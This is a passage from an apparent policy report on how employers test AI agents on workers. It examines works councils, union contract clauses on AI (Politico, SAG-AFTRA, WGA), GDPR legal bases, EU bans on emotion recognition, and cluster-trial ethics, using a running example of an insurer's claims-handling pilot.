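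Fifty-three percent of the council members reported that management involved them when it introduced new technologies. The German original, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, published in March 2026, divides this figure into 24% who were always involved and 29% who were regularly involved. Another 30% answered "sometimes" and 16% "rarely or never". The question covered all new technology, not AI alone, and involvement can mean much less than agreement. Only 35% regularly took part in planning, when an employer decides what a system will record.

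Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe the other half of the councils as being in a "conflict-ridden" world, where they have to fight even for rights that the law guarantees. That is a strong description of a group that includes the 30% who are sometimes involved, but the institute's earlier survey did find real differences between the groups. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, asked councils whether they agreed with management on how long to pilot AI before ordinary use. Of the councils that management regularly involved, 19% disagreed, compared with 51% of the others. In the companies that did not regularly involve the council, the length of a pilot was about as contentious as the use of outside experts, and more contentious than data protection.

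Councils often lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving, and their mistakes bind the whole workforce. In 2025, 37% of councils at companies with AI thought that management told them enough to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. Access to training had also improved, but the share with enough outside advice had fallen from 47% to 33%. Just over half of all the councils had done nothing to build up expertise on AI, and only 17% had used their right to an expert at the company's expense.

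Works agreements specifically on AI are still uncommon, but their number is growing fast. Four companies in the 2024 survey had one, and 31 did in 2025, about 13% of those whose councils answered that year. Among the companies surveyed in both years, the number rose from two to 12, so the increase is not only due to a change in the sample.

It is harder to establish whether councils improve the results for workers. In the 2024 survey, managers and councils both reported that staff accepted AI more where the council was regularly involved. The involvement may have increased acceptance, or managers may find it easier to involve the council when a system is harmless.

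Research on industrial robots offers a better comparison, between workplaces with and without councils. Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025) summarises a study by Findeisen, Schlenker and Dauth. When companies automated, workers with a council were less likely to lose their jobs, and their workplaces had more training and higher productivity growth. The union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation publishes Böckler Impuls, but the researchers work at the University of Konstanz and a federal employment research institute.

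The evidence on AI is weaker. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) uses a survey of works councils. Many councils reported a lighter workload after AI arrived, while the number of jobs rose slightly over two years. Böckler Impuls (2026) presents this as a sign that co-determination helps. But the survey covers only workplaces with a works council, so it cannot show whether those without one did worse. Bettina Kohlrausch, who directs the foundation's research institute and also credits co-determination, calls the findings a snapshot.

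Works councils that negotiate an end date for a test can point out that companies sometimes abandon AI. In the 2025 Weizenbaum survey, 40 companies had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement. Often the companies had expected too much of the technology.

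## What collective agreements say about AI and algorithmic management

A works council deals with one employer, using powers defined by law, while a trade union can bargain for a whole industry and negotiate most terms that employers will accept. In the United States, where workers generally cannot elect works councils, a union contract is usually their only way to get binding terms on a test of AI agents. A US union that wins a majority vote bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it. A German collective agreement directly binds only union members and the employers on the other side, though many employers apply it to all their staff.

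### Notice and bargaining

In December 2023, ZeniMax, a game publisher that Microsoft owns, agreed on AI terms with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) for about 300 employees who check games for faults. ZeniMax must notify the union when its use of AI may affect these employees' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The union can negotiate over workload or training, but it cannot veto the AI. With a clause like this, the claims handlers' union could get lower targets for the insurer's 12-week test, but it could not prevent the test.

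The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, obtained a narrower right in 2026. According to its summary of the new contract, a company that licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing. The union may then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the script's writer cannot refuse the licence. Actors have a similar clause, but it covers only licences that a studio sells to an unaffiliated company, so a studio that trains its own model on their performances does not have to give notice under it.

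### Politico's two AI tools

A dispute at the US news company Politico tested whether a union can enforce a notice clause. Politico's journalists ratified their first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

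In August 2024 the union began filing grievances (formal complaints under a contract) about two tools. One published live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and, later, the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, citing the journalists' own articles. Before the hearing, NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* alleged that one live summary had used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars.

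Managers argued that the tools were experiments and that the newsroom's standards did not apply to them. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, reports that Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and journalists did not review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its faulty reports as articles, he said no, because they did not reflect reality. If this defence had succeeded, an employer could have avoided most notice clauses by having another department run the test. The insurer, for example, could have said that its agent belonged to the IT department.

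In a binding decision on 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union. According to NewsGuild, he found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain. The company had placed the live summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing and had not corrected their errors. The Report-Builder's output was also unedited, and Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the arbitrator calling some of it "erroneous and even absurd". He concluded that AI was clearly better if the goal was speed, but that on accuracy and accountability these tools "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

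His comparison with human work may not help the next union much, because it concerned two products from 2024 and newer tools may be far more accurate. The notice clause will stay useful for longer, because Politico would have owed 60 days' notice even for a faultless tool.

The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that the company will close Report-Builder and will not revive the live summaries. NewsGuild is the winning side's parent union and naturally presents this as a complete victory, but both products are being discontinued.

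The union reached that result in May 2026, 21 months after its first grievance. The ruling alone took 15 months, and by then a 12-week pilot would have been over for about a year. A union that wants to enforce notice of a short test therefore needs a faster remedy. It could negotiate a clause that suspends use of the tool until an arbitrator decides, which would have a similar effect to the interim order that suspended a pilot in Nanterre.

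Damages are another remedy. The US actors' 2026 contract restricts the use of synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not resemble an identifiable actor. If a studio breaks these rules, the union can seek more than the pay a human would have earned in the role, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A studio therefore can't assume that a breach will cost it only the wages it saved.

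### Committees and limits on use

Just Eat's 2021 agreement with two Spanish unions, the first in Spain for a food delivery platform, set up a joint committee on the algorithm that organises couriers' work. The company must tell the committee which factors the algorithm uses and have people supervise the system. Spanish law already gave employee representatives a right to information about such algorithms. The agreement added a regular forum for complaints, which would suit a test of software that changes every week. But workers are still only being consulted if the committee can discuss a change but not block it.

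Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a stronger clause. Their contract, which runs to 2030, bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protection. This gives the union some control over what employers can try out on a working terminal.

Limits on how long a pilot may last are harder to find in published collective agreements. Provisional works agreements, such as the one on testing Workday, come closer to setting them. Some contracts treat an experiment as a reason to postpone negotiations. Under the actors' 2026 contract, the union may ask for talks about micro-dramas, short series shot in vertical format for phones, once a studio makes them "on more than an experimental basis". That is reasonable for a new kind of show, but a similar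 exception for AI would let an employer keep a test outside the contract for as long as it called the test an experiment. The handlers' union should instead set an end date, after which the agent stops unless both sides renew the agreement.

### Human review

Spain's 2021 agreement for the banking industry gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows them. An employee who disagrees with a decision made by an algorithm alone may request intervention by a person the bank has appointed. Much of this repeats Article 22 of the GDPR, but the agreement helps by letting employees know there is someone to ask.

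Contracts that the California Nurses Association has negotiated with hospitals deal with an earlier stage, treating technology as a source of information and options and leaving clinical decisions to the nurse. A similar rule would have helped the bank staff who had to explain loan refusals they could not change, since human review does little good if the reviewer is not allowed to overrule the system.

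Europe's banking and telecoms employers have also signed joint declarations on AI with UNI Europa, a federation of service unions. The declarations endorse human control, but they are statements of principle that an employee can't enforce against her employer as she could a collective agreement.

### Limits on using data, and a right to refuse

Under its contract with the Teamsters union, UPS may not dismiss a US driver for a first offence on the basis of GPS data alone, unless the driver was dishonest. That clause covers ordinary monitoring of drivers. A test of an AI agent needs a stricter one, because a log of corrections mixes the handler's errors with the agent's. The handlers' union could ask for a ban on using the log in discipline or appraisals, except in cases of fraud.

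*Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights* (Abraha, 2024), a guide for unions and works councils from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, advises unions to ban fully automated dismissal, emotion-detecting software, and continuous monitoring that is not strictly necessary for safety, security or protecting property. It also advises them to secure a right to audit algorithms and to bring complaints on behalf of groups of workers.

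The guide explains why the wording of such limits matters. In 2023 an administrative court in Hanover allowed Amazon to record individual warehouse workers' activity continuously, over the regional data protection authority's objection. The court accepted the company's business interests, including using the data for training, feedback and appraisals. If an agreement states which purposes count as legitimate, a judge has less to weigh up afterwards.

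Another of Abraha's proposals suits agents that change during a test. Under the GDPR, employers must assess risks before using data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must also seek the views of workers or their representatives "where appropriate", but the employer judges when that is. Abraha suggests that agreements should make this consultation mandatory and require a new review when the processing changes. The insurer would then have to consult the union again if it changed the model or sent the log to a new recipient.

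Film and television writers have the clearest right to refuse AI. According to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, a company cannot require a writer to use AI software when performing writing services. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI.

The contract also removes one reason for companies to pressure writers who refuse to use AI. It does not count AI output as literary or source material, so a company can't use an AI-written first draft to reduce a writer's credit and the rights that come with it. The 2026 contract keeps these protections. Still, a producer could prefer to hire writers who volunteer to use AI, and a writer who wasn't hired would struggle to prove that this was why.

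### A union floor under individual consent

The US actors' contracts combine union-negotiated terms with consent from each performer. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike for almost four months in 2023, partly over digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI.

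Under the contract that ended the strike, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or tell her at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. SAG-AFTRA (2024) obtained the same rule for network television. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains that the request for consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, have its own signature or initials, and include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. With limited exceptions, each new use requires new consent.

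Background actors are also guaranteed minimum pay when their replicas are reused. According to SAG-AFTRA's *How does the 48-hour notice for scanning work?*, a producer that wants to use a replica in another project must ask for consent again and pay at least the daily minimum each time. A background actor whose replica appears in ten later films would therefore earn at least ten days' pay, 20 times what the studios first offered. If a producer includes broader permission in the voucher the actor signs on set, that permission is void to the extent that it conflicts with the union contract.

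The contract also requires studios to get an actor's consent where, apart from state laws on the use of a person's likeness, they might not have needed it. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* says that employers own the material they create from an actor's work, and calls the consent requirement a bargained exception to employers' rights under copyright law. A union can likewise win a handler the power to refuse the insurer's log if she doesn't already have it.

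Abraha's advice seems to conflict with this. He recommends that employers rely on legal bases other than consent, and that unions identify uses for which consent is inadmissible, such as algorithmic management. He would allow consent where the worker clearly benefits and can withdraw without adverse consequences. The two approaches are compatible if consent is kept for measures that an employer can apply to one person at a time. A studio can scan one actor and not the next, and the insurer can log one handler's corrections, but workers cannot be separated in this way when they share an inbox.

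### Does the floor make the yes more voluntary?

The agreement improves the conditions under which an actor decides whether to consent. She has time to think, she knows what the studio will do with the replica, and no rival can undercut her by accepting half a day's pay. She can also ask the union whether the studio's description of the use is too vague.

A producer may refuse to hire an actor who will not be scanned. The union tells its members this and points out that producers did the same before the contract, but less openly. EU data protection authorities would be unlikely to consider such consent freely given. On the baseline account of coercion, the producer is only making an offer, as any employer does to a job applicant. That view becomes less convincing as scanning spreads, since an actor who refuses every scan could eventually find no parts.

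The contract mostly reduces what an actor loses by agreeing and does much less to reduce what she loses by refusing. Her consent is more voluntary after the first job because she has finished the work and been paid. Turning down a further use then costs her only the extra fee, so if she agrees to another film, she probably wants to be in it.

Under the 2026 contract, a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. This should prevent studios from scanning actors just in case, although a studio does not have to volunteer its reason to the actor.

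One actor's consent can also harm her colleagues. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike to the extent that the actor had agreed beforehand, so her consent could help break a strike she later joined. The 2026 contract forbids using a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work. Video game performers have a milder rule, which leaves the choice to each performer. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* reports that they may suspend consent for generating new material during a strike.

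SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements uses price to protect other performers. According to the union, generating a performance with a replica requires informed consent and costs one and a half times the session fee, plus the usual fees for later use. If a session costs $1,000, the replica costs $1,500. The higher price gives advertisers less reason to replace actors, and an actor who likes the arrangement earns more from it.

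The insurer's union could secure a stronger right to refuse than the actors' union did, because the handlers already have jobs. It could bar the insurer from making the log a condition of continued employment. If handlers also got extra pay for each week in the log and time to decide, a signature would be much better evidence of whether a handler was willing.

### How common such clauses are

UNI Global Union, UNI Europa's parent federation, keeps a database of clauses on AI and algorithmic management. The UC Berkeley Labor Center has published an inventory of hundreds of technology provisions in US contracts. Negotiators can use both to find wording, but not to estimate how common the clauses are, because both include only agreements that have such clauses.

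Surveys of union representatives suggest that collective agreements rarely cover AI. Brunnerová and colleagues (2024), who studied European service industries for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, found that only a minority of respondents had an agreement covering AI. Representatives interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true share is lower.

There is even less evidence of what the clauses achieve. The International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, has published case studies of negotiations over AI and algorithmic management in several countries. Case studies can explain how a union got a clause and what managers did next. To learn whether the clause improved anyone's work, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without it, which is difficult because workplaces with strong unions differ from others in many ways.

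### Who has no agreement

Only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2022 Pew survey in which about one in six journalists at US news outlets was a union member, and another 41% said they would join if they could. Temporary staff and freelancers, who have little power to refuse a test, are also among the hardest to organise.

Having a union does not guarantee a clause on AI. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that in one bargaining session in April, management at the New York Times rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one that would have required human oversight of any use of AI.

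Defenders of collective agreements can reply that the agreements may be a good solution even if few workers have them. Legislators can extend them, and in countries such as Spain an industry agreement already covers employees who never joined a union. But the employer of a handler who has no union today still needs some other justification for the test.

### The members who voted no

Agreements also bind people who opposed them. In 2026 the writers approved their contract by 4,282 votes to 456. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted on their contract were in favour, but turnout was only 19.3%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for the contract, and fewer than 2% voted against it.

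Union members want different things from AI. Before the 2023 vote, LAist interviewed an actor who imagined doing two jobs at once, one on set and one through his digital double. He also worried that stunt performers could lose work to the same technology.

A worker who disagrees with a limit on the employer usually loses little. An actor who would have sold her replica for half a day's pay must now be paid more, though some producers may no longer want it at that price. Dissenters can lose more when the agreement permits the employer to do something. If the handlers' union agrees that the insurer may log everyone, the insurer can log the three objectors too. US unions have a duty of fair representation, which forbids them to treat anyone they represent arbitrarily, with discrimination or in bad faith. This duty probably would not help the three, because it allows a union to accept a disadvantage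 for a few people in return for a benefit to most.

The actors' contracts contain the best answer to this objection. The union sets the terms and each performer then decides whether to be scanned, so a majority never consents for her. The insurer's union could handle the log the same way. Only the shared inbox would need one decision for everyone, with a second inbox for those who object. Unions also need limits on their own access to workers' data, since a handler may not want her union representative to read her mistakes either. Abraha advises employers to share only the personal data that unions need to supervise the agreement.

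### Consent in exchange for pay

A union may make concessions on AI in return for something else. The classic example of such a trade is the 1960 agreement on mechanisation between West Coast dockworkers and their employers. Employers became largely free to introduce machinery, and they paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund that supported early retirement and guaranteed earnings for fully registered dockers. A second class of dockers, who worked beside the same machines, did not qualify for these benefits.

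Writers also had other priorities in 2026. The WGA calls its health fund a key focus of the negotiations, which brought the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions. On AI training, writers got notice and a possible discussion. A union with limited bargaining power has to choose among its demands, and a veto over training data would do little for writers who lost their health insurance.

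A union can usually get workers more money for accepting a risk than they could get alone. The trade becomes unfair when some people bear the burden and others receive the money, as in 1960. If the insurer offers all 900 employees a raise in return for the log, the union can insist that the 40 handlers get a larger share and that each of them may still decline. A union can also negotiate pay and automation separately. The East and Gulf Coast dockworkers agreed on a 62% raise in October 2024 and went back to work, but continued to negotiate over automation until January.

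### Terms that go out of date

The actors' contract also shows how quickly definitions can become outdated. The 2023 terms described a replica made with the actor's physical participation, such as a scan on set, but by 2026 studios could make one from ordinary footage of the film. The Association of Talent Agents' summary describes what the union had to add or fix.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
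|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage, with no scan | The definition assumed that the actor took part | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
| Changes that stay within what the actor "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | No new consent, and no rule on which script counts | Only a script that the actor had received by the time she performed the scene counts |
| Using a replica to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
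| Using a replica that the actor already had | Consent needed, but no minimum pay | At least the daily rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them |

The union closed these gaps within three years, so the terms can change. However, the new contract lasts four years instead of three, until June 2030, which is a long time given how quickly AI is changing.

Unions can write clauses that go out of date more slowly. A duty like ZeniMax's, to give notice of any AI that affects members' work, applies however the AI works. A reopener clause lets either side resume talks on one subject before the contract expires. Outdated terms are less of a problem in a test, because the handlers' union need only give permission for 12 weeks and can change its terms before agreeing to another 12.

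## Testing without each worker's consent

The insurer can lawfully test its agent without asking each handler, even if the handlers have neither a works council nor a union contract. In the EU and the UK, it needs a legal basis for using their data and usually a written risk assessment, but most US states require neither.

### Legitimate interests

The most plausible legal basis for a test is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. This basis lets a private organisation use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason and the people concerned do not have a stronger interest in preventing that use. Serco relied on it for its attendance scanners, but the UK data protection regulator ruled against the company.

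The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its final guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. It requires an organisation to pursue a legitimate interest, to need the data for that purpose, and not to override stronger interests or rights of the people concerned. The organisation has to check and document these conditions before it starts. In *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, the lawyer Etienne Wery (2026) thinks the Board has relaxed its position since the 2024 draft but left some ambiguities.

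An interest counts only if it is lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". The insurer's interest in finding out whether the agent misreads policies easily meets these conditions. The insurer can't justify keeping the handlers' corrections by saying they might be useful one day.

To show necessity, the insurer must ask whether it could reasonably reach its aim just as effectively while restricting the handlers' rights less. If it could, it can't use this legal basis. Last, it weighs its interest against the effect on the handlers, considering what they can reasonably expect and any safeguards it adds. Handlers know that their employer can read their letters, but they probably don't expect it to keep every correction or to send the corrections to a supplier that also serves its competitors.

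The insurer has to go through these steps separately for each thing it wants to do, and it would probably get different answers.

| What the insurer wants to do | Is it necessary? | Does the insurer's interest prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Record which letters the agent drafted | Yes, to trace errors | Very likely |
| Log the text of corrections for 12 weeks | Yes, since only real handlers can show what needs correcting | Probably, if the log stays out of appraisals |
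| Keep each handler's name beside her corrections | Rarely, since a code or her years of experience would usually do | Doubtful |
| Send the corrections to the supplier | Only the text, with customers' and handlers' details removed | Doubtful if the supplier may use them for other clients |
| Rate handlers on their corrections | No, since the insurer already measures settled claims and errors | No |

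A handler has a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but it is weaker than a right to withdraw consent. She must give grounds relating to her own situation, and the insurer may continue if it shows compelling reasons that override hers. A handler whose corrections reveal her dyslexia has a stronger case than one who simply dislikes the log.

The insurer can offer more than the law requires by letting anyone leave the log without giving a reason. This safeguard would count in its favour when it weighs its interests against the workers'. Because the insurer would not be relying on consent, it would not have to prove that 37 people agreed freely. But it must describe the arrangement honestly. Collecting signatures under the heading "consent" while relying on legitimate interests would repeat PwC's mistake in Greece.

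To use the medical details in customers' files, the insurer needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data in addition to legitimate interests. This applies whatever the handlers have agreed to.

### Invented, masked or real data

Necessity often depends on whether a test needs real data. An employer can use synthetic data, invented records that describe no real person. It can also pseudonymise real records by replacing names with codes, but these records remain personal data for an employer that holds the key.

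The German judges in the Workday case did not have to decide whether invented records would have been enough for a software test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, advises developers to consider synthetic data before collecting personal data, and to replace, anonymise or pseudonymise any personal data they have collected where feasible. The draft concerns data taken from websites, but an employer could sensibly take the same steps in the same order.

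The insurer could start with invented claims, which would reveal crude faults, such as an agent that ignores the date of a storm. It could then run the agent on copies of settled claims, with the customers' names removed, and compare its letters with those the handlers sent. Neither stage involves a handler's live work. The insurer needs live claims only to learn what it can't learn from old ones, such as how long corrections take and whether handlers start to approve drafts without reading them.

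Masking protects workers much less in a group of 40 than in a group of 40,000. Suppose the log replaces names with codes but shows each handler's shift (one of three), office (one of two) and speciality (one of five). There are 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 possible combinations. If the 40 handlers were spread over them at random, about 11 would be expected to have a combination that nobody else has (40 × (29/30)³⁹). Their manager could easily identify those 11. The insurer would do better to drop these details or report only weekly totals for the team.

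In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, Digi then left a large amount of identifiable data there for almost a year and a half without any purpose, and the Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the ruling, a company may copy existing customer data for tests, because this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but must not keep the copy once the tests are over or the errors fixed.

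The insurer therefore needs an end date for its log as well as for the agent. A supplier that improves its agent every week could claim that the test never ends, so it never has to delete anything. The insurer can prevent this by setting a date in its contract with the supplier.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of data. In 2017, WP29 listed nine warning signs of high risk and advised that a use with two of them usually needs an assessment. The insurer's test has at least three: it monitors people systematically, uses new technology, and affects employees, whom WP29 counted as vulnerable because they cannot easily oppose their employer.

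The insurer would have to take these steps:

1. Describe what the agent and the log do with data, and for what purposes. This includes where the data go, who can read them, and when the insurer deletes them.
2. Assess whether each operation is necessary and proportionate. The insurer can reuse its work on legitimate interests here.
3. Identify the risks to the handlers and customers. A handler might get a lower rating because the agent's mistakes appear under her name, or lose her privacy because a colleague recognises her in the log.
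4. Choose measures against each risk, such as coded names, a ban on use in appraisals and a limit on errors at which the test stops.

The insurer must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the handlers' views where appropriate. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, as it easily could with a new language model.

If a high risk remains despite these measures, the insurer must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to answer and can take six more, so the consultation could last 14 weeks, two weeks longer than the test. The possible delay gives the insurer a reason to redesign the test to remove the risk, but it could also lead the insurer to understate the risk.

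The assessment's main weakness is that employers assess their own testing. They do not normally have to publish the assessment or show it to their staff, and in most cases no outsider reads it unless something goes wrong. Medical trials, by contrast, are reviewed before they start by an ethics committee whose members have no stake in the result.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to several EU digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, is already law, but the part on the GDPR is not.

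The Commission wants to add an article on AI to the GDPR. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the article would state explicitly that organisations may rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation of an AI system", subject to exceptions. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* interprets this as covering the training, testing and validation of AI, which would include a pilot like the insurer's.

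In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, had rejected the proposed new article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found it still missing from the draft in June. A leaked text from the Irish presidency restored it, and ETUCE, the education unions' federation, attacked that text in September in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

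On 21 October, the governments agreed on a position that includes the article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The governments and the Parliament must then negotiate with the Commission. Members of the Parliament disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 of their amendments in its *Ranking* (2026).

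Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, since companies' interests would typically prevail. It adds that the safeguards in the text add nothing, because the duties mentioned apply anyway. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software developers, notes that the weighing of interests would remain because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). The right to object would also apply to AI processing on any legal basis. The data protection authorities thought the article unnecessary. *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 statement by the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor, says organisations can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases.

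If Cornelißen is right, the insurer would gain little. The article would establish that testing an AI system can be a legitimate interest, which is the easiest condition to meet, but the insurer would still have to explain why it needs the handlers' names. If noyb is right, the insurer could probably skip weighing the interests, the hardest part of the argument, and the handlers would have to show why their interests should prevail.

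Other changes might affect workers more. In the governments' version, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people concerned. If the insurer sent its supplier a log with coded names, the supplier might be free to use it without following the GDPR, unless it processed the log on the insurer's behalf. Whether the supplier could identify anyone would depend on details such as shifts and specialities.

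The Commission also proposed to let organisations refuse some requests for access to personal data made for purposes other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. The researchers concluded that similar claims would become harder to win. A handler who suspects that the insurer logged her after she refused would face the same problem, since she needs the log to prove it. The authorities also objected to treating a request as abusive because of its purpose, and the governments' version is less explicit on this point.

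Under the Commission's proposal, a company could also claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The insurer could then defend letting its agent assign cases alone, even though a team leader used to assign them. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a critique by a labour law specialist, welcomes the plan for a single EU list of operations that need an impact assessment, because the list could require assessments of more workplace systems.

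### Practices that no signature can make lawful

The EU bans some practices even if workers consent. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine for a breach is up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has no exception for consent, so the insurer could not test software that detects stress in handlers' voices even if all 40 had asked for it.

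The ban covers only emotions that a system infers from biometric data. According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, biometric data includes facial expressions, voices and the way a person types, but not the content of what she writes. Software that judges a handler's mood from the words in her emails therefore falls outside the ban. The Commission also interprets the medical exception narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress at work. An app like Amellio, which the focus groups discussed, would probably be unlawful in the EU if it inferred emotions from a wearable sensor.

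The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process her private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work
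- predict whether she will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union
- infer sensitive facts such as her health, ethnic origin, migration status or religion
- identify her by comparing her biometric data with a database of other people's

The directive's ban on processing emotional data is not limited to biometric data, so a platform may not analyse the mood of a courier's messages either. The legislators explained in the preamble that platform workers often have no genuinely free choice when a platform asks for consent. Platforms must also give their impact assessments to workers' representatives, which would remove much of the secrecy that other employers can keep.

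A directive does not normally bind private companies directly, so a courier in a country that missed the 2 December 2026 deadline usually can't rely on it against her platform. The insurer's handlers are not platform workers, so the directive's protections don't cover them.

A ban of this kind overrides the choice of workers who would sincerely agree. It is easiest to defend where one person's agreement puts pressure on others, as with the error log, or where the technology is unreliable. Scientists dispute whether software can read emotions from faces or voices. If it can't, workers who agree to its use are agreeing to judgements that don't reflect what they feel.

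### How medicine tests on whole wards

Medical researchers also run some trials that individuals cannot avoid by refusing. In a cluster randomised trial, they assign whole groups, such as wards or villages, to one treatment or another. They do this when a measure affects the whole group at once, or when patients given different treatments would influence each other. Both conditions apply when an AI agent is tested in a shared claims inbox.

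The REDUCE MRSA trial, which Huang and colleagues published in 2013, compared ways of preventing infections in 74 intensive care units with about 74,000 patients. An ethics committee waived individual consent. In one group of hospitals, staff washed every patient with disinfectant and treated their noses with an antibiotic ointment, and bloodstream infections fell by 44%.

The design has a statistical cost, because people in one group resemble each other. If each group has m members and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1, researchers need

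1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many people as in a trial that assigns individuals. For teams of 40 handlers and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so 400 handlers in ten teams would tell the insurer about as much as 136 assigned one by one. An employer that tests whole teams thus exposes nearly three times as many workers to learn the same thing. That is a reason to test on individuals where possible, since individuals can also decline.

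The main ethical guidance on such trials is the Ottawa Statement, which Weijer and colleagues published in 2012. Under it, professionals as well as patients are research participants if, for example, researchers deliberately change their surroundings or collect identifiable private information about them. Participants must give informed consent before the treatment and any data collection begin, unless a research ethics committee waives the requirement. The committee may do so only if the study is not feasible without a waiver and poses no more than minimal risk.

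If the insurer had to follow the Ottawa Statement, it could not get a waiver of consent for its log, because it can run the log with volunteers. It would have a better argument for a waiver when the agent assigns cases from the shared inbox, where a single refusal could stop the test. But consent is feasible there too if the insurer sets up a second inbox. That test might also pose more than minimal risk if the agent's assignments affected ratings or bonuses.

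The statement also covers gatekeepers, such as hospital managers or village leaders. Gatekeepers may refuse to let their group take part, and researchers should ask their permission if the trial may substantially affect the group's interests. However, gatekeepers should not consent on behalf of the individuals in the group. The statement also asks ethics committees to pay special attention to people whose place in a hierarchy may make them less free to choose, which describes most employees.

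These rules do not bind employers, and hospitals have found ways around similar ones. In the FIRST trial of 2014–15, Bilimoria and colleagues assigned 117 US surgical training programmes either to the normal limits on working hours or to looser rules on the length of shifts and the rest between them. Under the looser rules, deaths and serious complications among patients did not increase, and trainees were no more dissatisfied with their training overall, though they reported more harm to their lives outside work.

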